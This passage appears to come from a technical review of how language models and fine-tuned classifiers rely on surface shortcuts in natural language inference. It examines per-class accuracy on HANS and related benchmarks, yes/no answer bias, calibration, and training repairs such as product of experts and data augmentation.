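The results for step-by-step prompting also have to be checked against entailment accuracy. Yuan and colleagues conclude that it notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, and they cite LLaMA2-13B, whose non-entailment accuracy on constituent items rose from 0.8% to 41.7%. But its entailment accuracy on those items fell from 95.9% to 53.9%, so the model was no better than before at telling the two classes apart. Mistral-7B did improve, with its average accuracy over the two classes rising from 68% to 75%. GPT-4's averages stayed the same.

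ChatGLM3-6B and LLaMA2-70B have nearly identical scores in the examples column, but for different reasons. ChatGLM3-6B accepted every HANS item, but its accuracy on the balanced MNLI sample was 35.6%, close to the 33.3% it would get by always answering "entailment". LLaMA2-70B accepted 98% of the HANS items and scored 57.8% on MNLI, so it must have correctly rejected at least 37% of the non-entailed MNLI pairs, compared with 3% of those in HANS. This means LLaMA2-70B was responding to something about the HANS items, most likely word overlap.

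The choice of examples also affects accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 examples from the shortcut sets themselves, its averages were 83% and 61%. They describe this as still worse than using no examples, but on HANS it is clearly better than the plain prompt's 65% and 61%. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025), the prompt included one solved example of each inference pattern under test, such as inferring permission from obligation. These examples raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 84% to 97%, while step-by-step prompting raised it only to 85%. Ozeki and colleagues caution that the gain may come from matching surface patterns, which is a reasonable worry when the examples share the form of the test items.

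### Do larger models rely more on shortcuts?

Yuan and colleagues also report that larger models are more prone to shortcuts, with or without examples. The LLaMA2 scores support this for only one of the four prompts, the one with examples alone, where non-entailment accuracy fell from 56% to 24% to 3% as model size increased. With the plain prompt, the 13B model did worst and the 70B model best. With both examples and reasoning, accuracy rose with size.

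Even the steady fall is hard to interpret, because the 7B model's 56% is below chance and its MNLI accuracy under the same prompt was only 40%. It scored 56% more because it had failed to learn the task than because it avoided the shortcut.

With the plain prompt, Llama 3 70B rejected more of the non-entailed lexical overlap items than the 8B model did (97% against 89%), but fewer of the subsequence items (40% against 48%) and far fewer of the constituent items (11% against 40%). Two or three model sizes are too few to establish a trend with size.

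### Twenty-nine models on "probably" and "might"

Hasan and colleagues report more recent scores by class on their July 2026 benchmark of 14,320 English prompts, built from ten valid and three invalid inference patterns. For example, "Savir must be at the party" supports the conclusion that Savir is probably there, but "Savir might be at the party" does not.

They tested 29 models:

- five sizes of Gemma 3, four of Gemma 4 and six of Qwen 3
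- three sizes of DeepSeek-R1, two Llama 3 models and two Aya-Expanse models
- Granite 3.2 8B and Mistral 7B
- Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and two sizes of GPT-oss

Step-by-step reasoning was turned off or set to its lowest level in models that allowed it, so the results measure quick answers, even for models designed to reason.

Each inference appears with a plain question ("Is it true that...?") and a negated one ("Is it false that...?"), which reverses the official answer. Each model therefore has four accuracies, one for each combination of valid or invalid inference and plain or negated question. Its accuracy on "yes" items is the mean of its accuracies on valid inferences with plain questions and invalid inferences with negated ones. Its accuracy on "no" items is the mean of the other two. The *competence floor* is the lower of these two means. Only nine models had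 a floor above chance (50%), and Gemma 4 31B had the highest, at 67.5%.

The plain questions alone give the entailment and non-entailment accuracies. The floor also depends on the negated questions, so it is not simply the lower of those two scores. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Valid inferences accepted | Invalid inferences rejected | Reported floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% | 67.5% |
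| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.3% | 82.7% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 72.7% | 88.9% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | 45.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.6% | 31.0% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 45.0% | 99.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% | 9.5% |

Only ten of the 29 models score above 50% on both classes on the plain questions, so the finding that most models fail does not depend on negation. But the floor understates how well the strongest models do. Gemma 4 31B, for example, is almost perfect on both classes on plain questions.

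One reason is that the official answers treat a conclusion that doesn't follow from the premise as false. After "Savir might be at the party", the benchmark expects "yes" to "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" But the premise neither entails nor contradicts that conclusion, so a model that answers "no" is correctly treating the hypothesis as neutral rather than contradicted. Asking "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" avoids the problem. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% (rounded) with the valid/invalid wording, compared with 85% for true/false.

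English speakers often use questions like "Does it not follow that...?" to invite agreement, which causes a different problem. Accuracy across all models fell to 29% with this wording. Gemma 4 31B and Sonnet 4.6 each scored 50% over "does it follow" and "does it not follow" together, and Opus 4.7 scored 51%. A model that gives the same answer to both forms scores exactly 50%, so these three seem to have treated both forms as the same question.

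Some failures are harder to excuse because the inference is plainly valid. For example, "It is probable that Savir and Ashwin will be at the party" entails that each of them will probably be there, but GPT-5.4-mini accepted this inference 66% of the time for Ashwin and only 23% for Savir.

Sonnet 4.6's lower score on invalid inferences is partly due to the content of the premises. It rejected the inference 96% of the time when the premises were that two people would each probably attend a party and the conclusion was that both probably would. It rejected the inference only 56% of the time when the premises were that one person would probably attend an event and would probably give a presentation, and the conclusion was that the person would probably do both. If the presentation is at the event, giving it involves attending, so the conclusion does follow.

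### The direction of the bias

In the table, Mistral 7B leans toward "yes" and Gemma 4 E2B toward "no". Other work also finds that the direction varies between models. In *Caliper* (2026), which tests models on questions about cause and effect, three of five models answered "no" more often and the other two answered "yes" more often. When nonsense terms replaced the ordinary ones, Qwen2.5-7B almost always answered "no" and Mistral-7B almost always answered "yes".

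The direction can also change within a model. Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, used simple arguments with "or" and "if", half of them fallacies. Models leaned toward "yes" when the sentences contained "may" and toward "no" when they contained "must". Wang and Shi's accuracies for each kind of argument imply these class scores:

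| | Valid arguments accepted | Fallacies rejected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 89% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98% | 74% |
| People | 73% | 46% |

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was fairly even across the classes. People leaned clearly toward "yes", unlike the workers who judged HANS, so this tendency is not unique to language models. Some of the fallacies are also tempting for a good reason. If "or" means "one but not both", then "Jane is watching a show or John is reading" and "John is reading" do imply that Jane is not watching.

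A model biased toward answering "no" can easily look careful. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) notes that an earlier benchmark of practical reasoning left open whether correct answers came from inference or from a cautious default. Accuracy on the entailed class can distinguish the two, because a model that defaults to "no" will get those items wrong. The two open-weight models the paper examined failed in opposite directions.

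Summary scores may conceal the bias. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, tested small models on SuperGLUE's diagnostic set, which has 460 entailed and 644 non-entailed pairs. Phi-3 Medium's F1 scores for the two classes were nearly equal, at 77.3 and 76.3, but together with its overall accuracy of 76.8%, they imply an entailment accuracy of about 95% and a non-entailment accuracy of about 64%. The smaller Llama 3.2 had an overall accuracy of 60.0%, just above the majority-class baseline of 58.3%. The same calculation gives it an entailment accuracy of about 87% and a non-entailment accuracy of about 41%.

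### Answer words, positions and labels

A model may answer "yes" because it judges that the hypothesis follows, because it favours the word "yes", or because it favours whichever option the prompt prints first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these causes by asking ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models about moral dilemmas in many equivalent forms. The forms varied in whether they asked if the model approved or opposed, whether "yes" or "no" came first, and whether A and B replaced both words.

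On Huang's scale, 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum in either direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a total bias of 0.91 toward "no", with 0.70 coming from the word and 0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no bias in the ordinary yes/no test (0.08), but it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 when the labels were neutral and the wording and order were balanced. Reasoning changed the pattern of biases without reliably removing them, although every component was small for Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning.

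Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so these figures cannot be converted into NLI accuracies. The design is easy to apply to NLI, where the correct label is known, so an analyst can measure bias and accuracy together.

The rule used to classify replies can also bias the scores. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of how 106 models respond to questions ending in "right?", sorted replies by their first word. "Correct" counted as agreement, but "incorrect" was not on the list for disagreement and so counted as a hedge. If an NLI analyst used this rule and marked hedges wrong, a model that replied "Correct" to every entailment item and "Incorrect" to every non-entailment item would score 100% on entailment and 0% on non-entailment.

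Unusable replies also lower scores. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 7B had an overall accuracy of 20%, mainly because 61.5% of its replies did not begin with a usable answer. It was right on about half of the rest. Hasan and colleagues had to restrict Qwen 3 4B to "yes" or "no" because up to 96% of its unrestricted replies were unusable.

Wang and Shi avoided the problem for open-weight models by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly. Their score is the average share of the combined "yes" and "no" probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. A model that always assigns 55% to the correct answer scores 55%, but it would score 100% under ordinary scoring, so the two scores are not comparable. The probabilities are unavailable for most commercial models.

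### Calibrating, and averaging over prompts

Where the probabilities are available, an analyst can estimate a model's preference for "yes" and remove it. Hasan and colleagues describe several such methods. The earliest, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, replaces the content of the question with something empty, such as "N/A", and records the answer. The corrected odds are

odds of "yes" for the pair ÷ odds of "yes" for the empty question.

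Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 on the empty question, which is odds of 4. For a real pair it gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, or odds of 2.33. Dividing 2.33 by 4 gives corrected odds of 0.58, a probability of 0.37, so the answer changes to "no".

The correction multiplies the odds for every pair by the same number. This shifts the threshold for answering "yes" but leaves the ranking of the pairs unchanged, so it cannot help a model that does not distinguish the classes. It also cannot fully correct a bias that varies from pair to pair, as BERT's did with word overlap. The empty question may introduce an error of its own. If "N/A" replaces both sentences, they match perfectly, and a model that relies on overlap will show a bias toward "yes" that it does not have on pairs with little overlap.

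A later method estimates the model's bias from its average answer over a batch of test items instead of its answer to an empty question. This works best if the batch contains about as many entailed as non-entailed pairs. If nine in ten pairs are entailed, a model that answers "yes" nine times in ten may be right every time, but the method would treat its high rate of "yes" answers as bias.

Asking complementary questions does not require probabilities. Suppose a model is asked about the same pair repeatedly, and answers "yes" 90% of the time to "Is it valid to conclude that...?" and 70% of the time to "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" Its support for entailment is 90% on the first question and 30% on the second. The average is 60%, and the 60-point gap measures the pull toward "yes". A model that always says "yes" averages 50%, which is correct because its answers carry no information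 about the pair. Swapping the printed order of the options and averaging again removes the effect of position, but not a preference for the affirmative verdict like GPT-5.6-Luna's.

Huang also let the models answer in free text and used a second model to record which course of action each answer chose. Judge models from two families gave the same result on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. For NLI, a model could answer in free text whether the hypothesis follows, and a second model could record the verdict without access to the correct label. An analyst should still check a sample by hand, since a judge that classified "not necessarily" as a hedge would lower non-entailment accuracy.

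### Current models and public test sets

Nobody seems to have published HANS scores by class for the frontier or reasoning models of 2026. The best current models would probably do well on both classes, given GPT-4's scores in 2024 and the high accuracies of newer models on other sets (Qwen2.5-72B on IMPLI's metaphors, for example), but this is an untested guess. Hasan and colleagues' results are the nearest substitute, but they cover other inferences, mostly without reasoning.

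This is partly because developers lost interest in NLI. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) checked the papers announcing major language models and found an NLI score only in GPT-3's. They therefore tested six models: Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models. All six were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Without examples in the prompt, they did poorly on most of the test sets. They did much better with even one example, so their low scores partly reflected unfamiliarity with the format.

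HANS has been public since 2019, so a model may have learned its items from the web. Madaan and colleagues trained two Llama-style models from scratch, which let them search the training data for test items. They marked an item as contaminated if enough of it consisted of eight-token sequences that also occurred in that data, then compared accuracy with and without the marked items. HANS had almost no matches. MNLI and SNLI had many, probably because their premises come from public texts, but removing the matching items barely changed the scores.

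This is good evidence for those two models on MNLI and SNLI. It is weaker for HANS, where many sentences, such as "The judge called the lawyer", are too short to contain an eight-token sequence. The check would also miss training items built from the same templates with other words, and it does not cover commercial models, whose training data outsiders cannot search. Contamination would normally raise the scores on both classes, so it is a reason to doubt high non-entailment scores rather than low ones.

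It is doubtful whether the older sets still separate strong models. In 2024 they separated large models from small ones. Llama 3.1 405B generally beat the 70B model, which beat the 8B one, and no model exceeded 70% on the hardest round of Adversarial NLI. But when Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the 405B model's errors on MNLI, every one involved some ambiguity. In a set of about 1,500 MNLI pairs, each labelled by 100 people, the most popular label differed from the official one for 32% of pairs. Scoring the model against the most popular label raised its accuracy from 64.0% to 69.7%.

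Merging neutral and contradiction would settle some of these disputes. For the premise "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit" and the hypothesis "Annexing Cuba is a great idea", 69 people chose contradiction and 31 chose neutral, so all 100 agreed on non-entailment. Merging would not settle the dispute over another pair, whose premise is that working on Liddy's campaign seemed better than working on Bob's, and whose hypothesis is that Liddy's seemed the best. The official label is neutral, but 66 people chose entailment. A model that also predicts entailment is marked wrong, which lowers its non-entailment accuracy.

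Among models that score near the top of such a test, a difference of a few points may reflect which readings a model tends to adopt. Scores by class can still distinguish models with similar overall accuracy. On the probability-word benchmark, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 75.6% and 75.1% overall, but on its plain questions Opus rejected 87% of the invalid inferences and Sonnet rejected 65%.

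## Raising non-entailment accuracy, and checking that the repair is real

A fine-tuned model adopts a shortcut partly because its training data contain few pairs on which the shortcut fails. The simplest repair is to add such pairs, and another is to change the training so that the shortcut does little to improve the model's performance. Both can raise non-entailment accuracy greatly, but sometimes only because the model now predicts non-entailment more often for every kind of pair, or because it has learned a different shortcut.

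### Training on HANS-like pairs

The 30,000 pairs that McCoy and colleagues added to MNLI came from the same thirty templates as HANS, although no pair was in both sets. BERT and ESIM then scored 99% or 100% on every part of HANS.

These scores are weak evidence that the models had learned grammar. DA, which cannot represent word order, scored 100% on the non-entailed constituent items and 74% on the non-entailed subsequence items, while scoring at least 96% on the entailed items of both kinds. It can only have done this by detecting particular words, such as "unless" or "probably". It scored 26% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items, where order matters most, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

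McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments to find out what carries over to new constructions. Each experiment left six of the thirty templates out of the added data and tested the model on those six. The table shows some of BERT's accuracies before and after this training. The added data left out both versions of the construction in the first six rows, but only the version being tested in the last two.

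| Construction left out | Entailed, before → after | Non-entailed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Subject followed by a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 100% → 100% | 25% → 97% |
| Relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 99% → 100% | 18% → 84% |
| "Certainly", or "probably" | 100% → 96% | 8% → 84% |
| Clause after "remembered that", or after "said that" | 99% → 43% | 22% → 98% |
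| Clause after "because", or after "if" or "unless" | 100% → 3% | 50% → 100% |
| Main clause beside "although", or beside "if" or "unless" | 100% → 97% | 0% → 17% |
| Passive | 100% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" (lexical overlap items) | 77% → 100% | 39% → 8% |

BERT improved greatly on the first three constructions, with almost no loss of accuracy on the entailed class. It scored 100% on clauses after "if" and "unless", but it had begun to reject nearly every clause of this form, including the valid ones after "because". Without the entailed column, that score would look like the best result.

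The passive results are the clearest case of a new shortcut. When the added data contained non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, BERT rejected every valid inference from a passive, although it had accepted all of them before. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. When the added data contained entailed passives but no non-entailed ones, BERT accepted every invalid inference from a passive.

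Averaged over all thirty templates, BERT's accuracy on constructions left out of the added data rose from 12% to 56% for non-entailed items and fell from 98% to 73% for entailed ones. The mean of the two classes rose from 55% to 64%, which is about what the original BERT would have scored if its bias were removed and its sensitivity stayed the same. These averages combine real successes with complete failures, and each figure comes from a single training run.

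McCoy and colleagues also used Dasgupta and colleagues' test of comparative sentences, which HANS lacks. In one pair, the premise is that a cat "is not more nasty than" a dog, and the hypothesis swaps the two animals. Training on the HANS-like pairs raised BERT's non-entailment accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. Entailment accuracy stayed at 100%, so BERT had not simply become more reluctant to accept hypotheses. McCoy and colleagues think long sentences benefited less because most HANS sentences are short.

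### A few hundred swapped sentences

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) found in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that a much smaller addition can also have a large effect. They swapped the subject and object in hypotheses from MNLI. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the non-entailed hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and trained 15 copies of BERT with each number.

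Average accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items of HANS rose from 28% to 73% with 1,215 pairs, and almost as much with 405. MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help, so the grammatical content of the swaps mattered.

Min and colleagues used these results to test the earlier suggestion that BERT represents enough grammar for HANS but does not learn from MNLI to use it. If this "missed connection" is the cause, adding a few examples of one construction should improve accuracy on others, and some of the results fit this prediction. The added data contained no items with relative clauses, but non-entailment accuracy on such items rose from 33% to 83%, while entailment accuracy fell only from 99% to 89%.

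The class scores for all the lexical overlap items also fit this explanation. Entailment accuracy fell from 96% to 77%, but non-entailment accuracy rose by more, so the mean of the two rose from 62% to 75%. Removing the original model's bias would have raised the mean to about 72% without any gain in sensitivity. BERT could apparently already separate many of these pairs, and the swapped sentences mainly stopped it from labelling nearly all of them as entailment.

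BERT did worse on passives, however, after training with 1,215 swaps. It accepted more of the reversed active versions of passive sentences (87%) than of the correct ones (67%). The added pairs may have taught it that a hypothesis is false when two nouns change places. That rule fails on passives, because "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", even though the nouns change places.

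A mixture of swaps and passives may be a better repair than swaps alone. In some of its passive pairs, the nouns change places but the hypothesis still follows from the premise. With 405 pairs, the mixture gave 92% on entailed and 64% on non-entailed lexical overlap items, compared with 77% and 71% for swaps alone. The mixture has the higher mean (78% against 74%), although Min and colleagues call swaps alone more effective, which is true only of the non-entailed class. They trained only five copies of the model with the mixture, so the difference may be due to chance.

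Another way to make word order matter is to train a model to recognise scrambled sentences. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, added one scrambled example for every normal one and gave the scrambled examples their own label, "invalid". BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed subsequence items of HANS rose from 0.6% to 38.1%, and on the constituent items from 2.7% to 11.5%. Entailment accuracy on both kinds stayed above 99%, but it fell unexpectedly on the lexical overlap items. In these items a valid hypothesis can rearrange the premise's words, so the cause may be similar to that of the errors on passive sentences after training on swaps.

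A model may mistake an odd but grammatical premise, such as "The senators paid in the office danced", for a scrambled one and give it the extra label, "invalid". If "invalid" counts as non-entailment in scoring, the model can get credit for this mistake.

### Why training on idioms helps less

Stowe and colleagues tried the same kind of repair on IMPLI. They divided the idioms into ten groups, added pairs from more and more groups to MNLI, and tested the smaller RoBERTa model on idioms from a group it had not been trained on. They tried adding pairs of both classes, only entailed pairs, and only non-entailed pairs. The added data helped only a little, and non-entailment accuracy never rose more than slightly above chance.

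A few hundred examples were probably enough for the swapped sentences because they share a rule. "The lawyer saw the actor" and "This collection contains 16 El Grecos" follow the same rule about subjects and objects, and BERT had already learned to tell subjects from objects before it was trained on MNLI. The examples only had to connect that knowledge to the task. Idioms share no such rule, so learning that "come clean" means "confess" does not help a model work out what "man of the cloth" means.

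The model could still learn something that applies to new idioms, such as a general tendency to reject definitions that match an idiom's literal words ("tailor" for "man of the cloth"). The small gains suggest that it learned little of this, or that what it learned was not enough. Stowe and colleagues conclude that language models are inherently limited in representing some figurative language. This conclusion is too strong, because the experiment tested only idioms missing from the added pairs. Testing idioms from the added pairs in new sentences would show whether the model can learn their meanings from examples.

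### Making the shortcut useless during training

It is also possible to leave the training pairs alone and change the loss. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, describe a method called a *product of experts*:

1. Train a weak model that can use only the shortcut. For HANS, its input is a set of features describing which words the two sentences share.
2. Train the main model on the same data, but compute the loss from the two models' combined answer. The weak model stays fixed.
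3. Discard the weak model and use the main model alone.

Let p be the main model's probabilities for the three labels and b the weak model's. The combined probabilities are

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b),

which means multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the products so that they sum to 1. If y is the correct label, the loss is −ln p̂(y). The size of its gradient with respect to the main model's score for the correct label is 1 − p̂(y), whereas in ordinary training it is 1 − p(y). So when the weak model already makes the combined answer nearly right, the main model has little to learn from the pair.

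For example, suppose the main model starts by giving each label a probability of one third. When all the words match, the weak model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.892, which is the true share of entailment among such examples in MNLI, and gives each of the other two labels 0.054.

| Pair with full overlap | Gradient, ordinary training | Gradient, product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label is entailment | 0.667 | 0.108 |
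| Correct label is neutral | 0.667 | 0.946 |

The pair that the shortcut solves now has about a sixth of its former effect, and the pair that contradicts it has more than before. In ordinary training on MNLI, the 2,158 supporting pairs raise the "entailment" score by a total of 1,439, and the 261 counterexamples lower it by only 87. With the product of experts, both totals are 233. Preferring "entailment" just because the words match therefore no longer reduces the main model's training loss, though learning what distinguishes the counterexamples still does.

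The method assumes that, once the label is known, the shortcut's features carry no information about the rest of the pair. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when this is false. They added two tokens to MNLI hypotheses. The first usually indicated the correct label, and the second showed when the first was random. When the first token was random, the main model gave an average probability of 22.5% to the label that token indicated, while a model that ignored the token would be expected to give 33%. The main model had learned to cancel out the weak model's mistakes, so it was biased against that label once the weak model was removed.

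To fix this, they let the main model set the weight of log b for each pair, which raised the 22.5% to 34.5%. On some other data, the main model set the weight to zero and learned the shortcut itself, so they added a penalty to discourage this. They chose the penalty's strength using the test set, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. Scores for this version are therefore likely somewhat too high.

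Min and colleagues collected HANS scores for several such methods, including versions of the product of experts by Mahabadi and Henderson and by He and colleagues. The table shows the scores averaged over the three heuristics. The sensitivities (d′) are again rough.

| Training method for BERT | Entailment | Non-entailment | Mean | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (100 copies) | 98% | 15% | 57% | 1.0 |
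| Adjustable weight and penalty (Clark and colleagues) | 78% | 61% | 69% | 1.0 |
| Product of experts (He and colleagues) | 75% | 58% | 66% | 0.9 |
| Product of experts (Mahabadi and Henderson) | 96% | 37% | 67% | 1.4 |
| Extra weight on difficult training pairs | 87% | 61% | 74% | 1.4 |

The version by Clark and colleagues quadrupled non-entailment accuracy, but its d′ is the same as ordinary BERT's. Mahabadi and Henderson's version has much lower non-entailment accuracy but separates the classes better.

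Every HANS pair has full overlap, and ordinary BERT accepts far too many of them, so a model that has stopped treating overlap as proof of entailment should accept fewer. A change of bias on HANS is therefore not necessarily a failure. But a model that has become less likely to accept pairs of every kind would have the same scores. Entailed pairs with few shared words can distinguish the two, because a general bias against entailment would lower accuracy on them, while removing the overlap shortcut should not.

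### A comparison of methods on BERT and RoBERTa

Ravuru and Srivastava used the shortcuts that they had confirmed by editing sentences to compare six repairs with ordinary training. Several of the methods divide the MNLI pairs into groups by label and by whether a shortcut's cue is present:

- DFR-FT trains the model further on groups of equal size.
- PoE is a product of experts whose weak model receives only the cues.
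- Weighted PoE also gives more weight to pairs from rare groups.
- SCER penalises errors in the worst group and reliance on an internal direction associated with the cue. For NLI, the cue was negation.
- JTT trains a model, then trains again with extra weight on the pairs it got wrong.
- LEACE erases the directions in the model's internal activations that encode the cues.

The table gives accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent items, in that order, averaged over three training runs. The entailment columns are calculated from overall accuracy, since half of the HANS pairs are entailed. All figures are percentages.

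| Method | BERT, non-entailment | BERT, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.5 / 1.4 / 5.3 | 99 | 80.5 / 30.2 / 40.7 | 98 |
| DFR-FT | 27.2 / 6.2 / 15.7 | 97 | 86.3 / 34.4 / 47.1 | 98 |
| PoE | 54.3 / 15.3 / 29.0 | 95 | 88.4 / 36.4 / 52.0 | 97 |
| Weighted PoE | 55.5 / 19.3 / 34.7 | 93 | 90.2 / 39.8 / 55.2 | 95 |
| SCER | 36.0 / 6.7 / 21.2 | 98 | 81.8 / 27.8 / 46.0 | 99 |
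| JTT | 34.2 / 25.5 / 34.0 | 85 | 74.3 / 37.3 / 40.2 | 94 |
| LEACE | 50.2 / 35.8 / 34.3 | 75 | 94.9 / 59.3 / 63.1 | 71 |

Ravuru and Srivastava report that entailment accuracy stayed above 97% for every method except LEACE, which scored 72% with BERT and 59% with RoBERTa. These figures do not match the overall scores, perhaps because they cover only some of the entailed items. By either set of figures, LEACE seriously reduced entailment accuracy, and weighted PoE is the best of the methods that kept most of it with BERT.

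LEACE has the highest non-entailment scores for RoBERTa, so anyone comparing methods on that class alone would have chosen it. With BERT, it also lowered MNLI accuracy by about 15 points and SNLI accuracy from 80% to 63%. One likely reason is that word overlap is useful evidence of entailment when a model doesn't rely on it alone.

Weighted PoE lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points and left its SNLI accuracy unchanged. Even after this repair, BERT did worse on all three kinds of non-entailed item than RoBERTa with ordinary training. Changing the pretrained model helped more than any of the repairs. Weighted PoE raised RoBERTa's scores further, but RoBERTa's d′ was about 2 both before and after, so most of that gain came from a change in bias.

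It is also unclear how much of BERT's gain came from removing the overlap shortcut. With SCER, which used only the negation cue, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap items still rose from 9.5% to 36.0%. In another comparison, BERT scored 40% on these items in one run with PoE, even though PoE's weak model received only single-word cues, which cannot express overlap between two sentences. Ordinary BERT's 9.5% was also unusually low, since 100 copies in an earlier study averaged 28%.

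Ravuru and Srivastava repeated their editing test on some of the repaired BERT models to measure reliance on the cues directly. The effect of removing a cue shrank by an average of 62% after DFR-FT and 52% after PoE. Yet PoE brought the larger gain on HANS, so a model can rely less on the known cues and still fail most of the items designed to detect that reliance.

### Checks on a repair

The following checks can distinguish a real repair from a shifted bias or a new shortcut. They also apply to prompt changes, since solved examples and step-by-step instructions often raised the score on one class but lowered it on the other.

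1. Compare both class accuracies before and after the repair, on the same items, and d′ as well if neither score is close to 0% or 100%. If the items come in matched pairs, compare pair accuracy too.

2. Test constructions that were not in the added data, again in both classes. Some should look like the added pairs but have the opposite label, as the passives did in the experiments by McCoy and colleagues. A model that has learned a new shortcut will fail on these first.

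3. Use a second challenge set with different vocabulary and sentence lengths. The comparatives revealed that BERT's improvement hardly extended to long sentences. At least one set should include entailed pairs with few shared words, since HANS cannot detect a general reluctance to accept them.

4. Retest on the original test set and report the classes separately. About a third of MNLI pairs are entailed, so a fall of one point in overall accuracy could be a fall of three points in entailment accuracy. A large drop is a clear warning, but an unchanged score is weak evidence that the repair worked, because so few MNLI pairs have full overlap.

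5. Train several copies, and choose the settings without using the test set. The three PoE runs with BERT scored 37%, 51% and 75% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items. With so few runs and so much variation, the 95% interval around their average of 54% runs from about 7% to 100%. Weighted PoE's gain on constituent items, from 5.3% to 34.7%, is much more secure, because the standard deviation between runs was only about one point.
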